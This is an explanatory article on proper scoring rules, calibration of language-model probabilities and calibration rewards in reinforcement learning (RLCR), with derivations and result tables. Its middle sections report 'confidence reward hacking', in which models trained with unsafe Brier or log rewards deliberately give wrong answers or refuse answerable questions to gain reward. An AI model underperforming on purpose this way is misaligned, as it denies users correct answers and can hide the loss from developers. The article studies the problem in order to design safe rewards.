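# Proper scoring rule rewards and the meaning of a language model's probabilities after reinforcement learning

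## What a model's probabilities mean before and after reinforcement learning

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text, and its probabilities become predictions of how text continues. Afterwards they usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model still computes a probability for every token, but the probability now describes how often the model will produce that token. Such a distribution over actions is called a policy, and it can earn a high reward without matching the frequency of anything in the world.

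That is a problem for anyone who wants to read a model's confidence off its probabilities. One remedy is to have the model write a probability next to its answer, such as "0.7", and to reward that number with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule grades probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Proper scoring rules go back at least to 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed one for weather forecasts. Whether the rewarded numbers are predictions again, and whether they reflect anything like a belief, depends first on what each training objective rewards.

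### Pretraining as prediction of text

Pretraining minimises log loss. At each position in a training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a context that writers continue with answer A 70% of the time and with answer B 30% of the time. If the model gives A the probability a, its expected loss is

−0.7 ln a − 0.3 ln(1 − a).

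The slope is zero where 0.7/a = 0.3/(1 − a), which means a = 0.7. The loss is lowest there, at 0.611. At a = 0.9 it is 0.765, and at a = 1 it is infinite, because the model has ruled out something that happens 30% of the time. With any number of possible continuations, expected loss is still lowest when the model's probabilities match the data's. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that expected log loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, and pretraining applies it trillions of times.

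No real model reaches the minimum of the pretraining loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why its probabilities should match frequencies anyway. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers whenever its top answer has 70%. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no simple adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The explanation also relies on the plausible assumption that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments.

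Their experiments support the theory. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped answers with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Over more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia, nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even models with under a billion parameters. The same models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step first. This is consistent with the theory, because a model cannot correct the odds of its final answer at the first token if that answer depends on reasoning it has not yet generated.

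A pretrained model's probabilities are about text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, which means approximating the distribution that produced the data, in this case documents. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes the probability of a text from the probability of what it describes. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. They also favour "heads" when the prompt describes a fair coin. These are reasonable predictions of what someone would write, but poor estimates of the colour of a banana or the result of a coin flip. The two probabilities match only where texts report events accurately and about as often as they happen. Multiple-choice exam questions come fairly close to that, because the letter printed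 after the question is usually the correct answer.

### What a 0/1 reward does instead

Keep the two answers, and suppose now that A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usual choice in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train models on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. A policy that gives A with probability a earns on average

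0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a.

This is a straight line that is highest at a = 1. Always answering A earns 0.7, whereas answering A 70% of the time, the log-loss optimum, earns 0.58.

A single training step shows the same difference. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of A. Under log loss, the expected update is proportional to 0.7 − a, so it raises a when a is below 0.7 and lowers it when a is above 0.7, which keeps it near 0.7. Under the 0/1 reward, the expected update is proportional to 0.4a(1 − a), which is positive for every a between 0 and 1, so a keeps rising toward 1, but more slowly as it gets close.

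Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a general version for whole responses: without a term that rewards variety, expected accuracy is highest when one correct response has all the probability. Their wording is slightly too strong, because any mixture of correct responses gives the same expected accuracy, though including wrong responses always lowers it. In their training, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

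Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained distribution. The penalty makes the final probabilities less extreme, but they still aren't predictions. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pretrained model, the best policy multiplies the pretrained odds of A against B by e^(0.4/β), where 0.4 is the difference in reward between them. If the pretrained odds are 70:30, A's final probability is 0.78 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 0.1. It therefore depends on the pretrained odds, the reward and the developer's choice of β.

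A 0/1 reward also favours guessing. "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why confident falsehoods persist after post-training, because most of the benchmarks that developers optimise for use the same grading.

If the model also states a confidence but the reward depends only on the answer, "0.2" and "0.95" have the same expected reward. A single update may still change the stated confidence, because common algorithms such as GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to the same question, give credit to the whole response when the answer is right. But if the confidence comes after the answer and doesn't affect the score, these changes average out to zero. The stated confidence therefore gets no training signal of its own, though it can still drift as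 training changes the parameters it shares with everything else the model generates.

### Stated and sampling probabilities, ignorance and chance

So a model has two quite separate things that people call its confidence. Its sampling probability for an answer is the probability with which it generates that answer. A researcher can compute this from the model's output layer, or estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting. Its stated probability is a number in the text. A model can answer "Paris" in 99 samples out of 100 and write "0.7" after every one of them, and there is no contradiction in that, because no step of the computation ties the number to the count. (The string "0.7" has a sampling probability too, which is a different matter again.)

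Wagner and Abend argue that a model's probability for an event should be read from the number it states. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a user who wants the best guess should always get "heads", and one who wants the probability should get 0.7. A single distribution over the words "heads" and "tails" cannot both always produce "heads" and give it a probability of 0.7, but a model that writes out its estimate can state 0.7 and still guess heads. This argument does not show that the number a given model states is accurate.

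The coin is also an easy case because its uncertainty comes from chance, whereas most questions that people ask language models have settled answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday isn't random, so the uncertainty here is epistemic (from ignorance) rather than aleatoric (from chance). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that once a model has given its answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1, and a number in between is useful only to a predictor that lacks information or computing time.

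When a forecaster doesn't know the answer to a question, the "true probability" that a proper scoring rule is supposed to elicit has to be a frequency: the share of questions it gets right among all those that leave it in the same position. This probability depends on the forecaster as much as on the question, and it changes when the forecaster learns something. The scoring rule doesn't distinguish this ignorance from chance, so a report of 0.5 on a half-remembered date receives the same penalty as a report of 0.5 on a coin toss.

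### How a proper scoring rule works

Write p for the true probability and q for the reported one. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. With probability p the forecaster pays (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it pays q². The expected cost is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

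The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report q. The other term, (q − p)², is zero only when q = p, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty, and the rule is strictly proper. For p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1.

This works because the distance between report and outcome is squared. If the penalty were the plain distance, its expected value at p = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. Like the expected 0/1 reward, this is linear in q, so the forecaster again does best by overstating the probability.

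Reporting 0.8 instead of an honest 0.7 raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, while the penalty for an honest 0.7 on any single question is either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on the outcome. Training can therefore distinguish a slightly overconfident forecaster from a calibrated one only by averaging over many questions. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but it has no lower bound. A forecaster who reports 1 and is wrong scores minus infinity.

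*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, reports Brier's remark that his score could not be "gamed". The derivation above supports him as long as p is fixed, as it is for a weather forecaster, who cannot affect whether it rains. It does not cover how a language model chooses an answer before rating it, and that choice affects p, the probability that the answer is correct.

### Calibration and resolution

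Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the forecasts by probability into bins, often ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. A perfect score is 0.

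Calibration is also easy to achieve. If half of all days are rainy, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will be rainy. The forecast lacks resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. AUROC measures a closely related quality for answers, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence does not separate correct answers from wrong ones at all and 1 when it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast leaves it unchanged.

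The Brier score combines both qualities. Group the forecasts by their value q, write f for the share of events that happened in a group, and write b for the base rate, the share that happened overall. Then, averaging over the groups by size,

Brier score = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

These terms are calibration error, resolution and base uncertainty. Base uncertainty is the score that a constant forecast of the base rate would get. Allan Murphy published this split in 1973, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that strictly proper scores in general have an analogous one, even for outcomes with more than two possible values.

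We can illustrate these terms by comparing three forecasters in a place where it rains on 80% of days in one half of the year and 20% in the other.

| Forecast | ECE | AUROC | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 in the wet half, 0.2 in the dry half | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 in the wet half, 0 in the dry half | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

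The overconfident forecaster in the last row has by far the worst ECE but still beats the constant forecast, because the information in its forecasts improves its score more than its exaggeration worsens it. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition (2013)* requires, as a minimum, that a useful forecast have more resolution than calibration error, which is equivalent to beating the base rate.

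When current models have to forecast without looking anything up, they do at best slightly better than a constant forecast of the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) put 3,000 settled prediction-market questions to six models with no access to news. On the questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four of Anthropic's Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast of the base rate scored about 0.216, and a small Qwen model did worse, at 0.234.

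### Early measurements, 2022 and 2023

Researchers noticed that post-training affects calibration well before reasoning models trained with RLVR became common. Reinforcement learning at that time used human feedback (RLHF). People compared answers, and developers trained a reward model to predict which ones people preferred, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

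*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, measuring the sampling probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But calibration was sensitive to format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

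Kadavath and colleagues then tried a version of the model after RLHF as a "quick experiment". Its calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three different tests. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution by taking each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling, which turns 97% into 80% when there are two options. So this round of RLHF had mostly made the model's probabilities too extreme, while leaving their order informative. They warned that heavier training might do damage that no temperature could undo.

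OpenAI published a similar comparison the next year in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It used a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and again measured confidence as the model's probability for each of the letters A to D. For the pretrained model, the plot of accuracy against confidence ran close to the diagonal, and OpenAI called the model "highly calibrated". After post-training, the curve moved away from the diagonal, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two plots are famous, but they are weak evidence because they cover one model and one test and don't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training.

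Later work has tried to separate the effects of the training stages. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on identical data in three ways. They measured confidence on open-ended questions as the model's probability of "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct, and on classification tasks as its probability for the chosen label.

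| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (log loss) | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE also fell under GRPO and DPO, so the results do not quite support Xie and colleagues' view of this as a case of reward training degrading confidence. They attribute the drop to accuracy rising while confidence stayed high, which by itself narrows the gap between the two. The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning. The experiment does show that some training with log loss repairs calibration, while more reward training leaves most of the miscalibration in place.

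Every measurement so far in this line of work used sampling probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the probabilities that models write in their answers are better calibrated. They gave five models trained with RLHF about 2,800 questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For the sampling probability, they drew ten answers per question and took the share of the most common one. For the stated probability, they asked the model for guesses with a probability for each and kept the most probable guess. The table gives the ECE of the sampling probabilities and of the stated probabilities from the prompt that asked for four guesses.

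| Model | TriviaQA, sampling | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampling | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampling | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
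| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

Stated probabilities have lower calibration error than sampling in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by more than half. Much of this advantage comes from the prompt. When Tian and colleagues asked for a single guess on SciQ, GPT-4's ECE was 0.201, hardly better than with sampling, and both Claude models did worse than with sampling. The comparison also slightly favors stated probabilities for Claude, because the researchers sampled Claude at a default setting that cuts off unlikely tokens and so inflates the share of the most common answer.

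Better calibrated probabilities were not always more informative. Tian and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy on only the questions where it was most confident, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On TriviaQA, Claude 1 scored 0.915 by this measure with its sampling probabilities and 0.814 with the probabilities it stated when giving four guesses. The stated probabilities were about as well calibrated as the sampling probabilities, but noticeably less useful for identifying the questions it would get wrong.

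Still, the result was surprising at the time, and encouraging, because none of these methods fine-tuned the models to state better probabilities.

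## Log-score rewards and the incentive to answer wrongly

Researchers next trained the stated probabilities themselves, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. *SaySelf* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. According to *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model using measurements of how often its answers were right, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. Improving the answers was a secondary aim.

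### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the log score instead. If the model states probability c that its answer is correct, the reward is ln c when the answer is correct and ln(1 − c) when it is wrong. As with log loss in pretraining, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, the true chance of being correct. To keep the reward finite, they clipped c to the range 0.001 to 0.999, so a wrong answer with full confidence scores −6.9 instead of minus infinity. They also rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change the best value of c.

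The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Even after clipping, the penalty for a wrong answer is so much larger at 10 than at 9 that the model should choose 10 only if its chance of being right is above about 0.98.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA. The model answered each question, then gave its confidence in a separate step. The training algorithm treated the answer as a fixed input, like the question, and applied the reward only to the confidence. The model therefore had no incentive to change its answers, although the answers could still drift because both steps used the same parameters.

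| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Stated confidence after log-score training | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more, although it was right only 63% of the time. Training almost eliminated this miscalibration and made the stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but didn't change accuracy. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The probe was about as well calibrated as the trained model but separated right answers from wrong ones less well, as measured by AUROC. The comparison isn't exact, because the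 answers the probe judged came from a different prompt and were less accurate.

Training also lowered ECE in four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, but more error remained in three of them. All four started between 0.27 and 0.54. ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama 3.1, but only to 0.092 for Gemma 2 and to 0.130 and 0.148 for two Qwen 2.5 models. The probe had a lower ECE than the trained confidence for all four.

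*Rewarding Doubt* suggests that the training produces a "general confidence awareness", but its evidence is mixed. The researchers tested the TriviaQA-trained Llama 3 model on two multiple-choice tests without further training. On MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. The probe did worse on both tests. Some of the model's ability to recognise its own errors therefore transferred, though it was much weaker than on trivia, and calibration improved only on MedQA.

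### Why a deliberate error can pay

The reward in *Rewarding Doubt* could not affect the model's answers. But developers who want to improve a model's reasoning and calibration together have to reward both, and then training can change p, the probability that the answer is correct, as well as c, the model's stated confidence.

Suppose the whole reward is the negative Brier score. A model that tries its best, succeeds with probability p and honestly states c = p has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The model can instead earn 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Failing on purpose therefore earns a higher expected reward, even on a question the model would get right 95% of the time. The log score creates the same incentive.

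The obvious repair is to add 1 for a correct answer. With the log score, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expected reward for an honest attempt is negative for every p below about 0.65. A deliberate error with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so it earns a higher reward on those questions. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a Brier penalty of double weight, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p(2p − 1), which is negative below 0.5. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under each reward, to be compared with 0 for the deliberate error.

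| Chance of success | Brier only | Log only | Correctness + log | Correctness + 2 × Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. The incentive applies to each question separately, so a model could learn to answer hard questions wrongly while improving on easy ones. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy might then rise, and a developer who watches only that measure might miss the problem.

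### Which rewards are safe

To find out which rewards avoid the problem, Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions, f(c) for a correct answer with stated confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They set three conditions.

- **Interpretability:** f rises with c and g falls, so higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- **Proper scoring:** for every p, the expected reward p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c) is highest at c = p.
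- **Best effort:** the value of an honest attempt, V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), rises with p, so the model always gains from a better chance of being right.

They prove that proper scoring already implies interpretability, so the other two conditions do the work. Proper scoring requires the slope of the expected reward to be zero at c = p, which means

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.

The slope of V is f(p) − g(p) plus this expression, which is zero, so the slope is f(p) − g(p). Best effort therefore means that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence. Because f rises and g falls as confidence increases, it is enough to check this at a confidence of 0.

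Under their theorem, which combines these steps, a reward is safe if and only if f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are the same function, that function is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. If the shared function is negative everywhere, only the honest confidence maximises the expected reward. A plain 0/1 reward is safe in the weaker sense, because it never favours a wrong answer but doesn't favour an honest confidence over any other.

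By the last part of the theorem, the Brier score alone fails because, at confidence 0, a correct answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Adding 1 for correctness makes both rewards 0, which is just enough, as Damani and colleagues had already proved by a different method. Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping this bonus lowers the correct answer's reward to −1, so the reward fails again. The log score fails however large the bonus is, because a correct answer with confidence 0 earns minus infinity.

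Clipping the stated probability can remove the log score's incentive to answer wrongly if the score's weight is small enough. With the limits from *Rewarding Doubt*, 0.001 and 0.999, a developer could add the clipped score to a 0/1 reward at any weight up to about 0.145 without creating that incentive.

### Rewards from abstention thresholds

Kalai and colleagues propose another way to discourage guessing. The grader announces a confidence threshold t and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, and answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 0.75.

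Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, combine many thresholds into one reward. A model that states 0.6 counts as having answered at every threshold below 0.6 and abstained at every threshold above it. If w(t) is the weight given to threshold t, the rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. Weights of 2(1 − t), which emphasise low thresholds, give f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². This is a reward of 1 for correctness minus the ordinary Brier penalty.

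Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form, apart from constants added to f and g, where the constant added to f must be at least as large as the one added to g. Rewards of this form are safe because an honest model answers only at thresholds where it expects to gain, so its expected reward is never below 0, and a deliberate error never earns more than 0.

### Which rewards produced deliberate errors

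Tan and colleagues then trained three small models to answer questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100, rewarding both together. Their fullest results are for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which they trained separately on four datasets. Two of these, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems. The third, HotpotQA, supplies ten passages with each question, two of which are relevant. The fourth is a modified HotpotQA, in which the researchers removed two passages from every question: two irrelevant ones in the easy third, one relevant and one irrelevant in the medium third, and both relevant ones in the hard third. The table gives accuracy after training.

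| Reward | Safe? | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
| Log only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | No | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | No | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | Yes, with clipping | 66.6% | 43.3% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
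| Correctness + Brier | Yes | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
| Brier-log hybrid | Yes | 66.8% | 26.4% | 64.4% | 40.1% |

When the scoring rule was the only reward, the model almost completely stopped giving correct answers. The effects of the two unsafe combinations varied greatly by dataset, and the break-even points of 0.65 and 0.5 explain much of the variation. A model trained only for correctness gets 42% of DeepMath right, which is below both break-even points, and the unsafe rewards wiped out accuracy on that dataset. The same model gets 66% of HotpotQA right, which is just above the higher one, and the unsafe rewards reduced accuracy little there.

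On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty and the log score both reduced accuracy proportionally most on the hard questions. Training with correctness alone gave accuracies of 63%, 42% and 21% on the easy, medium and hard questions. These fell to 53%, 23% and 10% with the doubled Brier penalty, and to 20%, 6% and 2% with the log score.

These were mostly refusals, such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grader counts as wrong. Tan and colleagues used another model to count how often Qwen3-4B refused the hard questions. Qwen3-4B refused 66% of them after training with correctness plus log, 53% with the doubled Brier penalty, and 6% with correctness alone. Refusing is reasonable when both relevant passages are missing, and some users would prefer it to a guess. But the model also refuses questions it would have answered correctly, including many for which it had all the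 information it needed.

The incentive did not always produce the behaviour. Gemma 4 E2B, trained on the modified HotpotQA with correctness plus log, rarely refused and reached 42% accuracy, slightly more than with correctness alone. Yet the doubled Brier penalty, which has a lower break-even point and so should create a weaker incentive, cut its accuracy to 30%. Gemma was trained for only 60 steps, compared with 500 for Qwen 2.5, and may not have had time to find the strategy that earns more reward. Qwen3-4B did not give up on DeepMath under either unsafe combination, but formatting failures make its results there hard to compare. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when the hacking occurs.

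Removing the incentive to answer wrongly doesn't guarantee good answers either. The Brier-log hybrid has no such incentive but reached only 26% on DeepMath. One likely cause is that the extra reward for a correct answer, f(c) − g(c), is small when the model is usually wrong. At a confidence of 0.2, it is 1 for a plain correctness reward, 0.4 with the Brier penalty and 0.22 for the hybrid. This small difference may also explain why Qwen3-4B, trained with correctness plus Brier, still refused 25% of the hard questions on the modified HotpotQA, compared with 27% before training.

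### From overconfident to underconfident

Strictly proper rewards differ in how they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model's answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct. Under the Brier penalty, stating a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 0.7. Under the hybrid, stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and stating 0.5 by only 0.05, so a model that is unsure of its chance of being correct does better to err on the low side.

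Tan and colleagues constructed two families of safe rewards, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, to cover the range between a plain correctness reward and the hybrid. A larger k moves the reward further from the Brier penalty, toward overconfidence in the first family and underconfidence in the second. The table lists the rewards in the predicted order, from most to least overconfident, and shows Qwen 2.5's average confidence minus accuracy after training. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

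| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
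| Brier-log hybrid | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The prediction holds at the overconfident end, where the first two rewards are clearly worse than the others on most datasets. From Overconfidence-4 downwards, the differences are small and the order is inconsistent.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in these averages. With the Brier penalty on BigMath, the model was underconfident by 0.09 on the easiest third of problems and overconfident by 0.19 on the hardest third.

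Overconfidence-1000 is strictly proper, yet on HotpotQA it left the model as overconfident as a reward that ignores confidence did. Its penalty for overstating confidence is very weak. If an answer has a 0.66 chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 1 instead of 0.66 lowers the expected reward by only 0.011, compared with 0.116 under the Brier penalty.

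## RLCR: adding a Brier penalty to a correctness reward

The "correctness + Brier" reward from the last section is better known as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Damani and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, and several later studies use it as their baseline.

### What an honest attempt earns

The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a stated probability q that the answer is correct. It gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At q = 0.8, that is 0.96 or −0.64. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

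p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the second term of the last expression contains q, and it is zero when q = p. An honest report therefore maximizes the expected reward for any answer, and that maximum is p². Since p² increases with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. If A is correct with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, honest reports give expected rewards of 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 gets a reward of 0.

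The answer itself is still an action chosen for reward. A policy that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with an honest probability after each, receives an average reward of 0.37, compared with 0.49 for always giving A. RLCR therefore pushes the sampling probability of A toward 1, as RLVR does, and trains only the stated probability to match a frequency.

RLCR also still rewards guessing, because p² is positive even when p is tiny. Damani and colleagues give the example of a question from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, that asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. Their RLVR model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with full confidence. Their RLCR model was also wrong, answering "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but it gave the reader some warning by noting that this was not a well-known name in oceanography and stating a confidence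 of 0.25.

### The main experiment

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, sampling 32 responses per question. They trained it separately on 20,000 questions from the modified HotpotQA described earlier, in which many questions lack relevant passages, and on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. After giving its answer, the RLCR model had to write an analysis of what might be wrong with its solution before stating a probability.

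They compared RLCR with an RLVR model that was trained on the same data and then asked for its confidence. They also estimated confidence in the RLVR model's answers in two other ways: with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether each answer was correct, and with the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows the results after training on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA test included both relevant passages for every question. The unfamiliar tasks are six other tests of facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

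| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | Brier, HotpotQA | Brier, unfamiliar | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, second model | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
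| RLVR, token probability | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, and the difference in accuracy was well within the margin of error of about 3 points. It also matched or beat the second model, which takes far more compute to run. The RLVR model's token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR on HotpotQA, so they still ranked its answers quite well, although they were much too high.

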